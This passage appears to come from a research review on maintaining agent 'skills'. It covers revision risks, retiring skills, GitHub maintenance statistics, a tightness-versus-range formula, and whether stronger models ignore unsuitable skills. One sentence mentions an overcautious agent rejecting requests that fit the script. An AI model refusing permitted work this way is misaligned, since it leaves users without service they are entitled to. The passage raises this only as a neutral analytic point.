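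People or agents can revise a skill after each failure, but *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes three risks of repeated revision. An edit may fit the latest case so closely that the rule no longer suits earlier ones, correct additions may fill the skill with incidental details, and a new version may overwrite something useful. After the coffee machine case, for example, the shop might add "always refund the person who paid". This rule would be wrong for the man who won his machine in a raffle if the shop wants to give such customers a gift card.

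*SKILL-KD* reduces these problems by linking each rule to the runs behind it, so the model revising a skill can look up earlier cases before changing it. In one example, this let the model replace accumulated patches with six general rules totaling 522 words. In SkillHarness, updating skills raised success by 2.4 to 2.8 points, which on WASP was only one or two tasks.

Researchers have hardly tested ways to retire old skills. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace that ranks unreliable skills lower and removes those with confirmed failures from its search results until they pass a new check. Software on each agent's computer tests the underlying web services every six hours. The system counts consecutive failures, but its developers are still working on the rule for automatically downgrading a skill based on that count.

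Such tests can detect a web service that no longer responds, but not a skill that gives bad advice. To find bad advice, a library could track the results of runs that use each skill. Deleting skills based on those results would probably help reliably only if the system judged the results accurately, as in Xiong and colleagues' experiments with memory.

### Maintenance in practice

The best evidence on how people maintain skills is *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of public skills on GitHub between September 2025 and April 2026. It covered 84,200 skills and about 751,000 changes. Of these skills, 58.5% had been revised fewer than five times after their creation. The study left out skills with three or fewer recorded versions, so skills are normally revised even less often than this figure suggests.

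Most of the revisions look like early adjustments rather than long-term maintenance. When developers revised a skill again, they did so within a week 83.1% of the time and after more than a month 6.0% of the time. Agent Skills had existed for only about six months when the study period ended, so it is too early to tell how well people maintain old skills.

Many skills also lack the parts that would make them less rigid. Of the skills in the study, 28.9% don't state when to use them, about half have no steps for recovering from a failure, and only 35.2% include steps for verifying the result. Developers rarely add these parts later. Among 5,628 frequently revised skills, recovery steps accounted for 7.1% of the changed parts and verification steps for 4.7%.

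About half of the changes to these frequently revised skills improved something that already worked, for example by adding detail or making the skill easier to find. Roughly 18% updated a skill to match a change in its environment, such as a new data format or interface. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the changes, and its labels matched human reviewers' labels a little over 80% of the time.

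Editing a skill to improve its security may not make it safer. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on 876 changes that developers had made for this purpose. With one scanner, the number of serious warnings fell after 15.2% of the changes and rose after 12.5%. With the other, it fell after 10.8% and rose after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, but the result suggests that developers should test a skill again after editing it.

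### The trade-off between tightness and range

A tighter skill leaves fewer decisions to the model. This prevents errors on the requests the skill was designed for, but it also prevents the model from correcting the skill on other requests. Chen and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their own system, where skills that broke a task into very small steps became rigid. They also found that very broad skills left out conditions the agent needed.

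Let *r* be the share of a skill's uses that fall within its proper range. Suppose a tighter version succeeds *G* percentage points more often inside that range and *L* points less often outside it. The tighter version is better overall if *r* × *G* is greater than (1 − *r*) × *L*, which means that

*r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a refund script succeeds on 98% of the requests it was designed for and 5% of others, while a text skill succeeds on 85% and 60% of the same two groups. Then *G* is 13, *L* is 55, and the script is better only if *r* is above about 81%. When *r* is 95%, the script succeeds on 93% of requests overall and the text skill on 84%. When *r* is 75%, the script succeeds on 75% and the text skill on 79%.

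The agent can raise *r* by recognizing requests that don't fit the script. If a quarter of requests don't fit and the agent uses the script for every request, *r* is 75%. If it recognizes four out of five unsuitable requests and handles them another way, *r* rises to about 94%, and the script is clearly the better choice. An overcautious agent would lose some of this benefit by also rejecting requests that do fit.

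The formula weights all failures equally. A shop may prefer a skill that stops and asks for help on a gift return to one that pays the wrong person, even if both count as failures in a test. The shop can also make some parts of a skill stricter than others, for example by fixing the order of the policy check and payment while letting the agent decide who gets the money.

### Whether stronger models can ignore bad skills

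A defender of skills can argue that rigidity is a problem of weak models, because a strong model will notice when a skill doesn't fit and ignore it. Some evidence supports this. The github-actions-templates skill lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 22.8 points but barely affected the other three combinations of agent and model, which gained an average of 0.7 points. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 seldom opened any skill when the right ones were missing.

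In SWE-Skills-Bench, the asyncio-patterns skill lowered scores by 16 to 19 points with all three models, though none was among the strongest available. In the Skill-Use benchmark, even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 opened some skills they didn't need. In the SkillsBench 3D-scan task, agents ran the self-generated script without questioning its debatable assumption about the units.

A direct test would give successive models correct, unsuitable and outdated versions of the same skills and measure how often each model followed them. The correct versions matter because a model that often ignores skills would do well on the other two and still be unreliable. It might recognize that the refund skill doesn't fit the coffee machine, but also skip the policy check on an ordinary return because the check seems unnecessary.

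A model can use good judgment only where the system leaves it a choice. If every refund has to go through the script and the script has the wrong recipient, the agent can't pay the right person, so it needs a way to pass the case to staff.
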